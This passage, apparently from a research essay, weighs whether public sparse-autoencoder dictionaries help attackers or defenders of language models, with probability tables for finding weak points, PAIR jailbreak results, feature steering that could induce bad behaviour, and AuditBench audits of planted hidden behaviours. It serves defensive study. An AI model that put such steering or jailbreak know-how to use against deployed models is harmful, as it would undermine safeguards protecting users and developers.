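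A 30% chance doesn't require a particularly bad dictionary. If each of the four conditions for finding a weak point (coverage, firing, labelling and effect on behaviour) holds with the same probability, given that the earlier ones hold, then $c$ is that probability to the fourth power:

| Chance that each condition holds | Chance of finding a given weak point | At least one of 10 | All 10 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
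| 90% | 66% | 99.998% | 1.5% |
| 74% | 30% | 97% | 0.0006% |
| 50% | 6% | 48% | about one in a trillion |

Even when each condition holds 90% of the time, a defender who relied on the dictionary alone would almost certainly miss a weak point, while an attacker would probably find one unless the dictionary was much worse.

Shared blind spots change both figures. Suppose the dictionary is equally likely to suit the model's weak points well, revealing each with a probability of 55%, or badly, revealing each with a probability of 5%. The average is still 30%, but the chance of finding at least one falls from 97% to 70%. The chance of finding all 10 rises about 200-fold, but only to 0.13%.

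A defender who searches first can remove some weak points before the attacker looks. If both have a 30% chance of finding each of the 10, and their searches are independent, the attacker's chance of finding one that the defender missed is

$$1 - (1 - 0.7 \times 0.3)^{10} \approx 91\%$$

If the defender found and fixed 90% of the weak points, the attacker would still have a 26% chance of success. But if both used the same dictionary and found exactly the same weak points, the attacker would find nothing that the defender hadn't already fixed. The weak points that a public dictionary misses therefore matter less to a defender who searches it first, at least against an attacker who has no other tools. All of this assumes that the fixes work and don't create new weak points.

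### What each side gains

The calculation supports the view that an incomplete dictionary is enough for an attacker. The persona study by Wang and colleagues also shows that such a dictionary can contain latents that strongly influence dangerous behaviour. But they started from behaviour they could already see, which an attacker looking for an unknown weak point could not do. In AuditBench, where the AI agent didn't know what to look for, a report of active SAE latents helped little overall. An attacker who did find a promising latent would still need an input that worked on the deployed model.

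Others may think a dictionary adds little for an attacker who already has the weights. Such an attacker can test inputs directly, train linear probes or use newer tools that don't involve a dictionary. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have released one such tool, NLAs, for popular open models. Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, describe another public tool, the J++ lens, which uses one linear map per layer to read out the concepts a model represents at its intermediate layers.

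Some successful attacks don't need the weights either. PAIR uses only the target's replies, and it left the four undefended models in Assogba and colleagues' study with safety scores of 0.17 to 0.22, compared with 0.53 to 0.68 under the other jailbreaks. These are small models from 2024, so the scores are a poor guide to how PAIR would do against today's best-defended services.

Dictionaries also arguably help defenders at least as much as attackers. A developer has the training data, earlier versions of the model and records of how people use it, and can retrain the model when a search finds something. When faulty translations in the training data made Claude switch languages, an outsider with the same NLA could have suspected the cause but could not have checked or corrected the data. Assogba and colleagues warn that others could use their method of finding and steering features to cause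 bad behaviour instead of preventing it, though this would only work on a copy of the model whose activations they can edit.

So far, there is better evidence that dictionaries help defenders than that they help attackers. Assogba and colleagues found that steering with an SAE worked better than similar steering without one, and Wang and colleagues found that an SAE gave warning of a problem before their behavioural tests detected it. Neither study measured what an attacker would gain from the same dictionary, so these results don't show that defenders gain more. The evidence that dictionaries add little for attackers is mostly indirect, since it comes from how well other methods work.

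Researchers could compare attackers and defenders directly by planting several weak points in a model and giving a dictionary to half of each group. They could then count how many weak points the attackers exploited and the defenders fixed in the same amount of time. AuditBench did part of this by comparing an agent's success with and without an SAE, but the agent only had to describe the hidden behaviour, not exploit it on a deployed service or remove it from the model.
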